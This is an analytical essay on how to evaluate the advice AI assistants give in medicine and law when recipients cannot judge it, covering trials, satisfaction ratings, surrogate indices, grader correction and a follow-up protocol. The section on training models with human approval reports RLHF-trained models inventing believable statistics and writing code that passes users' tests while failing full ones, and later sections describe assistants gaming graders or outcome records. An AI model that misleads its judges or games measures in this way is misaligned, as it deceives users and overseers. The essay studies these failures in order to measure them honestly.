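In a randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and how urgently to seek care. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and they were no better than the control group at judging how urgently to seek care. An expert who checked only the models'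 own answers would have missed this failure.

Newer models have more medical knowledge but remain uneven at triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health's advice wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots recognised most mental health emergencies but often advised more urgent care than people needed. Neither study involved real patients.

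Recipients find it hard to recognise needlessly urgent advice. If a chatbot sends a man with harmless chest pain to hospital, he will probably go home relieved and think the chatbot was careful. He has no way to tell whether the trip was needless or a sensible precaution.

How much of this advice people follow is also uncertain. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of recent research, reports that people in experiments said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. It warns that the evidence comes largely from what people say they would do.

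### Legal advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison for law. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property, inspired by posts on a British legal advice forum, and collected answers from GPT-4o and from UK lawyers. UK residents then rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

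| | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, 50 people | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, 78 other people | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown, 50 people | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know who had written it. When they did know, there was no significant difference. Another 110 people could tell the two apart better than chance, so mistaking GPT-4o's writing for a lawyer's doesn't fully explain the preference for its advice.

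The researchers measured people's confidence and didn't check whose advice was right, but one of their examples shows how someone could be confident in wrong advice. A person building a fence says the council has rejected their planning application and told them to use plain timber. GPT-4o cites two Acts of Parliament and advises the person to comply. The lawyer replies that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed GPT-4o's advice would put up a fence they didn't want and probably never find out that they had a choice.

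There can be good reasons to prefer the chatbot's answer. Another question came from a tenant whose landlord had agreed to a dog but was now threatening eviction over it. The lawyer discussed whether a spoken agreement can change a written lease. GPT-4o was vaguer about the law but suggested contacting Shelter, a housing charity. A worried tenant might reasonably find that more useful.

The lawyers worked unpaid, one of them was a co-author, and the researchers cut the passages where lawyers restated the case. Paid lawyers might have written clearer advice, but a tenant comparing two answers would still mostly be judging how clear they were.

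### Training a model to convince its judges

If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training a model on their approval may teach it to be convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks where they knew the right answers. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B. One task was to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for the choice. The other was to write short programs.

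People then judged answers from before and after the training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
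| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became barely more accurate. The judges used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even when they failed the full set.

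In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether ordinary RLHF would have had this effect. They report that the code for the reading task cut off each story so early that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the story. When they repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, almost every time, and could only make up arguments for its choice.

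They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. However, they reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human judges. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was part of the design, because real judges also lack information.

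A developer who hires annotators should give them the documents they need, and the original figures probably exaggerate what happens when it does. But the tenant who clicks thumbs-up can't check her letter against the law, so a model trained on her click is in much the same position as the one that never saw the story. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products.

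### Satisfied patients and their health

Medicine has debated a similar question for longer. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) compared Americans' ratings of their doctors and health care with what happened to them afterwards. According to Medical News Today, the study used national survey responses from 51,946 people between 2000 and 2007. After adjustment for factors such as age and health, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter and 8% lower odds of an emergency department visit. They also spent 8.8% more on health care and were 26% more likely to die during the follow-up.

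Doctors may be keeping patients happy by giving them tests and drugs they don't need, some of which do harm. That would be a case of people being grateful for bad care, but the study can't establish it. Seriously ill people often see their doctors more, and may like them better for it. Adjusting for health removes this effect only as far as the survey recorded how ill people were. The Hospitalist reports that leaving out the sickest people barely changed the results for spending and hospital use.

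The size of the effect on deaths is also suspicious. Brenda Sirovich, a doctor who responded to the study, noted that the 26% excess in deaths was much larger than the excess in hospital admissions (quoted in *I can or can not get no satisfaction*). If unnecessary treatment were killing people, one would expect a bigger difference in treatment than in deaths. The estimate is imprecise too, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%, because only 1,396 people died.

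Hays, a researcher at UCLA, disputes that the study shows the danger of giving in to patients' demands. The ratings came from four questions about how well doctors communicated and one overall score, and none of these was about whether the doctor did what the patient wanted.

Studies of hospitals have found the opposite association. The Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes research by a Harvard team in which hospitals with higher patient scores had lower death and readmission rates. A well-run hospital may be both courteous and competent, so this doesn't show that pleasing patients keeps them alive either. Both findings can be true because one compares hospitals and the other compares individuals. When people can't judge an AI assistant's advice, a high rating can go with good or bad results, so somebody has to check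 the results separately.

### Blind review by experts

A company could ask qualified people to review a random sample of conversations, with the users' permission. If housing solicitors read 400 deposit letters and found serious mistakes in 32, the company could estimate that 8% of its letters had them, give or take about 2.7 percentage points. Sampling works less well for rare, disastrous mistakes. If the solicitors found none in 300 letters, as many as 1% of all letters could still contain one, which would be 10,000 in a million.

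Reviewers shouldn't know who wrote the advice, as the doctors in Shekar and colleagues' study showed. In the psychiatric triage study, the human coders couldn't see which chatbot had written an answer, which case it was about, the correct label or each other's ratings. The researchers also kept the coders' disagreements instead of settling them, which matters because a single agreed score can hide that professionals often disagree about advice.

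Reviewers also need the right expertise. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues had 161 people compare replies to 50 requests for advice on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each request had four replies: the top-rated human comment, another popular comment, and one each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Without knowing which was which, the raters ranked both models' replies above both human comments, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality except avoiding flattery.

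The researchers call these raters experts but acknowledge that they "may not technically be". They were online workers who said they had jobs such as teacher, personal trainer, counsellor or recruiter, and they spent about 21 minutes on two requests. Nobody acted on the advice, so the raters were guessing at its "long-term benefit".

Length may also have influenced the raters. In a second study with 49 raters, the top human comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies 191. When an LLM rewrote the human comments, they grew to 317 words, and raters ranked these versions best overall. Human comments that an LLM had edited using the raters' suggestions stayed at about 120 words and came last. Some of the extra words were presumably useful, but people short of time may take detail as a sign of quality, much like the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

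A reviewer of legal letters needs to know housing law, have time to look up the rules and see the tenant's contract. Beyond the contract, the reviewer sees only what the tenant told the assistant. If she didn't mention that she needed a reference from her landlord, the reviewer would have no reason to object to the letter's harsh tone.

### Second opinions and checks on process

The tenant could also ask somebody else. A second opinion from another chatbot costs almost nothing, but agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two chatbots each give a wrong answer to 10% of legal questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1% of questions. If half of each chatbot's mistakes came from the same out-of-date web pages, both would be wrong on just over 5%.

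A human professional makes different mistakes from the AI, provided they form their own view before reading the AI's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians made decisions about skin problems with help from an LLM. The invitation didn't tell them that some of the LLM's answers or citations were wrong. The LLM made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. If the charity's caseworker reads the assistant's letter before the tenant's contract, she may also be inclined to accept the letter.

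Checking how the assistant reached its advice is sometimes easier than checking whether the advice is right. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the custom of asking a mechanic for the replaced parts. Having the parts proves that he replaced them and may show whether they were faulty. When an assistant writes a legal letter for a tenant, the equivalent is a link to the rule the letter relies on. A reviewer could also check whether the assistant asked where the tenant lives and told her about any deadline.

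*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) builds this kind of check into a chatbot. The system picks one of 100 American Medical Association flowcharts and leads the patient through it, so anyone can later see which steps it took. In tests with simulated conversations, the right flowchart was among its top three choices 95.29% of the time, and it followed the steps correctly 99.10% of the time. But a chatbot can correctly follow every step of the wrong flowchart, and most personal problems have no flowchart. Rewarding an assistant for following a checklist may also produce one that asks every question and ignores the answers.

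### Outcome records

A company can compare many people's results to detect differences in the quality of advice that one person would miss. In the sore throat example, the patient can't tell whether the advice leads to recovery in 90% of cases or 80%. A company that randomly assigned only about 200 people to each kind of advice would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The best records are ones that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the advice, such as a court's judgment, the amount of deposit a landlord returned or a hospital's later diagnosis. Financial advice is harder to check because a good investment can lose money for years. The company would need to compare many customers in similar circumstances over a long period.

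Payment by results can give the adviser a reason to care about such records. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a garage that is paid only when the car runs has no incentive to do too little. It can still overcharge by billing for a new engine after tightening a bolt. Fin's pricing is similar, but it can count a customer's silence as a solved problem.

Outcome records also don't show when a good result could have been better or reached more simply. The tenant's £600 would be recorded as a success even if she was owed more, and the removal of a healthy appendix as a recovery. A qualified reviewer could catch both mistakes by looking at what each person originally needed.

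### What the recipient knows best

The tenant can't check the law in her letter, but she knows things about the advice that no solicitor could learn from a transcript. Hays argues that patients are the best source of information on communication, courtesy and respect, and on whether they could get care when they needed it. He sees their answers as a complement to technical measures of quality.

Only the recipient of a reply can say whether they feel respected. Kumar and colleagues asked raters whether each reply was supportive and respectful towards a stranger who had posted on Reddit, but the poster might have found a cheerful list of tips insulting.

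People also know whether they could act on the advice. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of someone who feels dizzy and asks a chatbot for help. The reply contains relevant medical information, but the person now needs to answer a question that comes at the very end. A doctor might mark the content as correct, but someone struggling to read the screen would never reach the question. Similarly, a solicitor may think a small claim is sound advice, but the tenant knows whether she can pay the court fee and take a day off work.

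Understanding is harder to check, because people know when they are confused but not when they have misunderstood. In Shekar and colleagues' study, people said they understood the low-accuracy answers about as well as the high-accuracy ones (4.48 and 4.58 out of 5), and both better than the doctors' answers (3.97). Asking the tenant to explain the letter in her own words, as clinicians do with the teach-back method, would therefore reveal more than asking whether it was clear. It would also give her a chance to mention the reference.

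## Combining cheap signals with checked outcomes

Blind review, follow-up calls and trials cost too much to use on every conversation, while ratings and message counts cost almost nothing. The table shows which of the five questions about the tenant's letter each kind of evidence answers. "Partly" means the evidence answers the question only for some people, or only if somebody asks something extra.

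| Evidence | Understood it? | Used it? | Did it work? | Better off than without it? | Endorses it later? | Cost | Delay | How a company or model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the spot | No | No | No | No | No | Very low | None | Flatter people, hide failures |
| Engagement | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Very low | Days to months | Make the product hard to leave |
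| Traces in conversations | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Low | Hours to days | Write what the grader likes |
| Later follow-up | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Medium | Days to months | Ask only satisfied people |
| Outcome records, such as court judgments | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Medium | Months | Turn away hard cases |
| Trials with a measured result | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, on average | No | High | Hours to months | Pick an easy measure |
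| Wellbeing trials | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, on average | Partly | High | Weeks | Compare with a waiting list |
| Expert review | No | No | Partly | No | No | High | Days | Write long, polished answers |

No single kind of evidence answers all five questions, and the kinds that are easiest to collect provide little information about the third and fourth. But a company can use a small amount of evidence that is harder to collect to find out how far to trust the easily collected evidence it has about everyone. Statisticians have developed methods for doing this, mostly for medicine, economics and surveys.

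### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

Suppose the charity wants to know which of two versions of its assistant gets more deposits back within six months, but has to choose sooner. It could use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome. Cancer trials often use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates in 1989. According to *Informed decision‐making*, he thought a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write his main condition as

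*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*,

where *W* is the treatment a person got, *Y* the final outcome, *S* the surrogate and *X* the person's background. In words, if two groups of similar people have the same surrogate result, knowing which treatment they got tells you nothing more about their final outcome.

A landlord's written offer to pay might meet this condition, if tenants with an offer are equally likely to get their money whichever version of the assistant wrote the letter. A thumbs-up wouldn't, because tenants who give one to a flattering letter are less likely to get their money than tenants who give one to a sound letter.

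One surrogate rarely captures the full effect, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index, the outcome predicted from past data for someone with those early results. In this made-up example, the charity knows how past tenants fared over six months and randomly assigns new tenants to version A or B.

| Situation after 14 days | Past tenants who got their money within six months | New tenants, version A | New tenants, version B |
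|---|---|---|---|
| Hadn't sent the letter | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Sent it, no offer yet | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Had an offer | 90% | 30% | 40% |

The index is 49% for version A (0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 90) and 56% for version B. After two weeks, the charity can estimate that the share of deposits recovered will be about seven percentage points higher with B.

This estimate depends on the random assignment, on Prentice's condition, and on what Athey and colleagues call comparability, meaning that an offer has to predict payment for new tenants as well as it did for past ones. The charity can't test Prentice's condition with these data because it has no final outcomes for the new tenants, and the past tenants used neither version.

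Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that followed people for nine years. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to predict them. Predictions based on employment, earnings and benefits over the first 18 months came close to the true long-term effect, and for average employment the standard errors were 35% smaller. (The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance.) They suggest that researchers build a library of surrogates that have passed such tests. Nobody seems to have one for advice from AI assistants.

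### How a surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased that risk. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

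It can happen because the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that don't go through the surrogate. A version of the assistant that threatens landlords with court might get more offers within 14 days, but some of those landlords might then dispute every deduction.

Another cause is a factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Determined tenants send their letters promptly and also keep following up with the landlord. If a new version pushes everyone to send the letter, more tenants will send it without being any more determined, so the index will overestimate how much the new version helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding can lead a company to make a change that raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

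It is less clear how often this happens. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, but they named changes to content quality as one exception. In one experiment, Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. People worked harder to refine their searches to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Sycophancy is arguably also a change in content quality, so reversals may be more common with assistants.

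Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, analyzed 200 A/B tests at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But the 14-day data identified as few as 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Both figures can be true if most tests show no clear effect at either time, since those tests count as agreement.

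The Netflix surrogates were early measurements of the outcome itself. The workshop's experts found this simple approach hard to outperform, and the charity could do the same by counting deposits returned by day 28. Thumbs-ups are a much less direct measure, and the evidence from Netflix doesn't support using them.

Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. One expert at the workshop described a company that finds that 7-day engagement predicts 60-day engagement, and then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running some long experiments.

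### Correcting a grader with 200 follow-ups

A company may also want to know simply how many people its assistant helped. An LLM grader can label every conversation, but its labels may be wrong in a consistent direction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to correct such labels with a small sample of true outcomes. Their estimate is

(average label over all conversations) + (average of outcome minus label, over the checked conversations).

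In a made-up case, a grader marks 80% of 10,000 conversations as helpful. The company follows up 200 of them, chosen at random, and learns what happened.

| | The help worked | It didn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marked it helpful | 124 | 44 | 168 |
| Grader marked it unhelpful | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

In the checked conversations, the grader's estimate of the success rate is 84% and the true rate is 64%, so the grader overstates success by 20 points. Subtracting those 20 points from 80% gives an estimate of 60%.

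That is lower than the 64% from the follow-ups alone because, by chance, the grader rated a slightly higher share of conversations favorably in the checked sample (84%) than overall (80%). This suggests that outcomes in the sample were also slightly better than average, so the method lowers the estimate.

The standard error is

√(Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*f* − *Y*)/*n*),

where *f* is the grader's label and *Y* the outcome, each counted as 1 or 0, *N* is the number of conversations and *n* the number checked. The grader wrongly marks 22% of the checked conversations as helpful and 2% as unhelpful, so Var(*f* − *Y*) is 0.24 − 0.20², or 0.20. The standard error is therefore √(0.16/10,000 + 0.20/200), or about 3.2 points. The follow-ups alone would give 3.4 points.

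So labelling 10,000 conversations improved the estimate about as much as 27 more follow-ups would have. The gain is small because the grader predicts outcomes poorly. Labelling a million conversations would barely improve the estimate further, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 follow-ups. A grader that was wrong in only 3% of cases in each direction would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points, which would take about 730 follow-ups without a grader.

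The uncorrected figure of 80% is probably about 20 points too high, even though its standard error is only 0.4 points, far smaller than those of the other estimates.

In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) improve the method by giving the grader less weight when it predicts poorly. In this example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of about 62% with a standard error of about 3.0 points. They say the weighted estimate is essentially never worse than one based on the checked cases alone.

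That guarantee holds for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that the company has to estimate the weight from the same few checked cases. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between labels and outcomes is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is about 0.07 for 200 checked cases and 0.24 for 20. The correlation in the example is about 0.47, so even 20 checks might be enough by this rule, though yes-or-no outcomes aren't normally distributed.

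A different correction, long used for imperfect medical tests, works from how often the grader recognises success and failure. It recognises 97% of the successes here but only 39% of the failures. The correction gives

(0.80 + 0.39 − 1)/(0.97 + 0.39 − 1),

or about 53%, with a standard error of about 7 points. Dividing by a number as small as 0.36 magnifies every error. The company would do better to ignore the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that this kind of correction can beat human checks alone, but only under certain conditions, which are easier to meet with a more accurate grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two.

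### When people don't answer

All of this assumes that the 200 checked conversations are a random sample of the 10,000. But suppose the company had contacted 500 people to get 200 answers. If the people who answered differ from those who didn't, the correction will be wrong, and so will the 64% from the follow-ups alone.

A company can correct part of the error when people's likelihood of answering depends on something it already knows about them. Suppose that half of the 500 people use the assistant regularly and half have used it only once.

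| | Contacted | Answered | Help worked | Grader's overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 250 | 150 | 70% | 16 points |
| One-time users | 250 | 50 | 46% | 32 points |

Regular users gave three-quarters of the answers but were only half of the people contacted. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate makes each group count for half. This raises the average overstatement from 20 to 24 points and lowers the estimate from 60% to 56%. The standard error also grows, to about 4.2 points, because the 50 one-time users who answered now represent half of all users. Weighting could not have corrected the imbalance if no one-time users had answered.

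Weighting fails when whether people answer depends on the outcome itself. Suppose half of the people who were helped answered, but only about 30% of the others did. The 128 successes among the answers would represent 256 of the 500 people, so the true success rate would be 51%. The company would see the same answers as before. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) finds that every method is biased in this situation, including one that ignores the grader.

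Researchers can sometimes use an instrumental variable, which here means something that affects whether people answer but not whether the help worked. For example, the company could offer a random half of people a £10 voucher for answering. If the success rate among those who answered was lower in the voucher group, people who are harder to reach probably did worse. Useful predictions are essentially impossible without such a variable or some other assumption, and *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) examines when such a variable makes them possible.

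The company may do better still by picking 60 of the 300 who didn't answer, at random, and calling them repeatedly. If it reached all 60 and the help had worked for 27 of them (45%), the overall estimate from the follow-ups would be 0.4 × 64 + 0.6 × 45, or about 53%. In practice it won't reach all 60, but the gap left by people who don't answer will be much smaller.

### Held-out groups

Even a perfect estimate of 60% wouldn't show how tenants would have fared without the assistant, so the charity also needs a held-out group of randomly chosen tenants who get its usual leaflet instead. These tenants have no conversations to grade, so the charity has to rely on follow-ups for them.

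Suppose 200 tenants in the held-out group answer and 52% have got their money back, compared with an estimated 60% in the assistant group. The 8-point difference could easily be chance, because its margin of error is about 9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the charity would need about 550 answers in each group.

When the charity compares two versions of the assistant, it can use the grader on both, but it should calculate the correction separately for each. Suppose the grader marks 80% of version A's conversations as helpful and 88% of version B's. If B sounds more confident but isn't more helpful, the grader may overstate A's success by 20 points and B's by 28, in which case both versions help 60% of people. Applying A's correction to B would give 68% and make B look better than A.

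Companies keep updating their products, so a group held out for months is compared with a series of changes rather than a single one, as Sigerson and colleagues note. If the developer replaces the model every few weeks, the charity should record which version each tenant used. It should also sample tenants rather than conversations, because otherwise frequent users will count many times.

### Why some outcomes should stay out of training

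Checked outcomes are the best data a developer has, which is an obvious reason to train on them. A model that learned which letters recovered deposits would probably write better letters. But outcomes used in training are no longer a fair test of the model.

The simplest problem is what Song and colleagues call double-dipping. If the company adjusts the grader's instructions until they fit the 200 checked conversations, the grader will look more accurate on those 200 than it is on the rest, so the correction will be too small and the margin of error too narrow.

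The assistant can also learn to improve the recorded outcome without helping tenants more. If the record only shows whether the landlord paid something, the assistant might learn to advise tenants to accept £100 of the £600 they are owed. It might also learn to discourage tenants with difficult cases from writing, since unsent letters aren't recorded as failures.

Even using a test to choose between versions makes its results less reliable. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and each estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, the best-looking one will appear about 6 points better than it is, on average. A fresh sample would reveal the overestimate.

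A sensible compromise is to divide the outcomes at random, train on one part, and hide the other from the training team. The hidden part should also record something the first doesn't, such as how much money the tenant was owed. Otherwise a model that has learned to recommend quick, small settlements will score well on both parts.

### A modest protocol for the deposit letter

A housing charity whose assistant writes 10,000 deposit letters a year could do the following:

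1. **Ask permission during the chat.** The assistant asks whether the charity may get in touch after the landlord's deadline, and has the tenant explain the letter in her own words.
2. **Assign tenants at random.** Most get the current version, and some get a new version or the usual leaflet. Anyone facing an urgent deadline gets a caseworker and stays out of the comparison.
3. **Follow up a random sample.** The charity contacts 500 tenants from each group about whether they sent the letter, how much they got back, and whether they would send it again. It keeps calling a random 60 of those who don't answer.
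4. **Check the law.** Housing solicitors review 100 letters without knowing which version wrote them or what happened. The sample includes letters that worked, because the tenant may have been owed more.
5. **Correct the grader.** An analyst combines the grader's labels with the answers, separately for each version, and weights for non-response.
6. **Act on the answers.** A caseworker calls any tenant who reports a problem, after the analyst has recorded her answer.

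The charity should also look separately at the tenants who are worse off, for example because they lost a reference or a tenancy. If the solicitors do 100 reviews a year at 20 minutes each, their part will take about 33 hours. The calls will probably cost more.

At 500 contacts per group and a 40% response rate, the protocol can detect only differences of roughly 13 points or more between the assistant and the leaflet. To detect smaller ones, the charity could pool results over several years, if the assistant didn't change much, or join with other charities. It would learn about serious faults much sooner, since a single solicitor's review can reveal one.

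### Who should hold and see the results

The charity should hold names, contact details and individual answers, because the tenants already deal with it and it can act on what they report. The solicitors need the letter and the tenancy agreement, but not the tenant's name. Each tenant should be able to see her own record and delete it.

The developer needs less information, so it should get only the overall results for each version and descriptions of faults, with personal details removed by the charity. With more detail, it could link an answer to an account, and a tenant who knows this may be less frank about a letter she regrets. If tenants agree to share their outcomes for training, the charity can pass on the training part and withhold the reserved part.

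A university researcher, another charity, or someone else who gains nothing from a good result should do the analysis. The housing charity isn't neutral either, since its funders may want to hear that the assistant works. The analyst should fix the main measure and the date of the analysis beforehand, and publish the success rate alongside the number of people contacted and the number who answered.

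Tenants should see the results too. A small panel of them should help decide what the charity asks, in the spirit of Tronto's "caring with".
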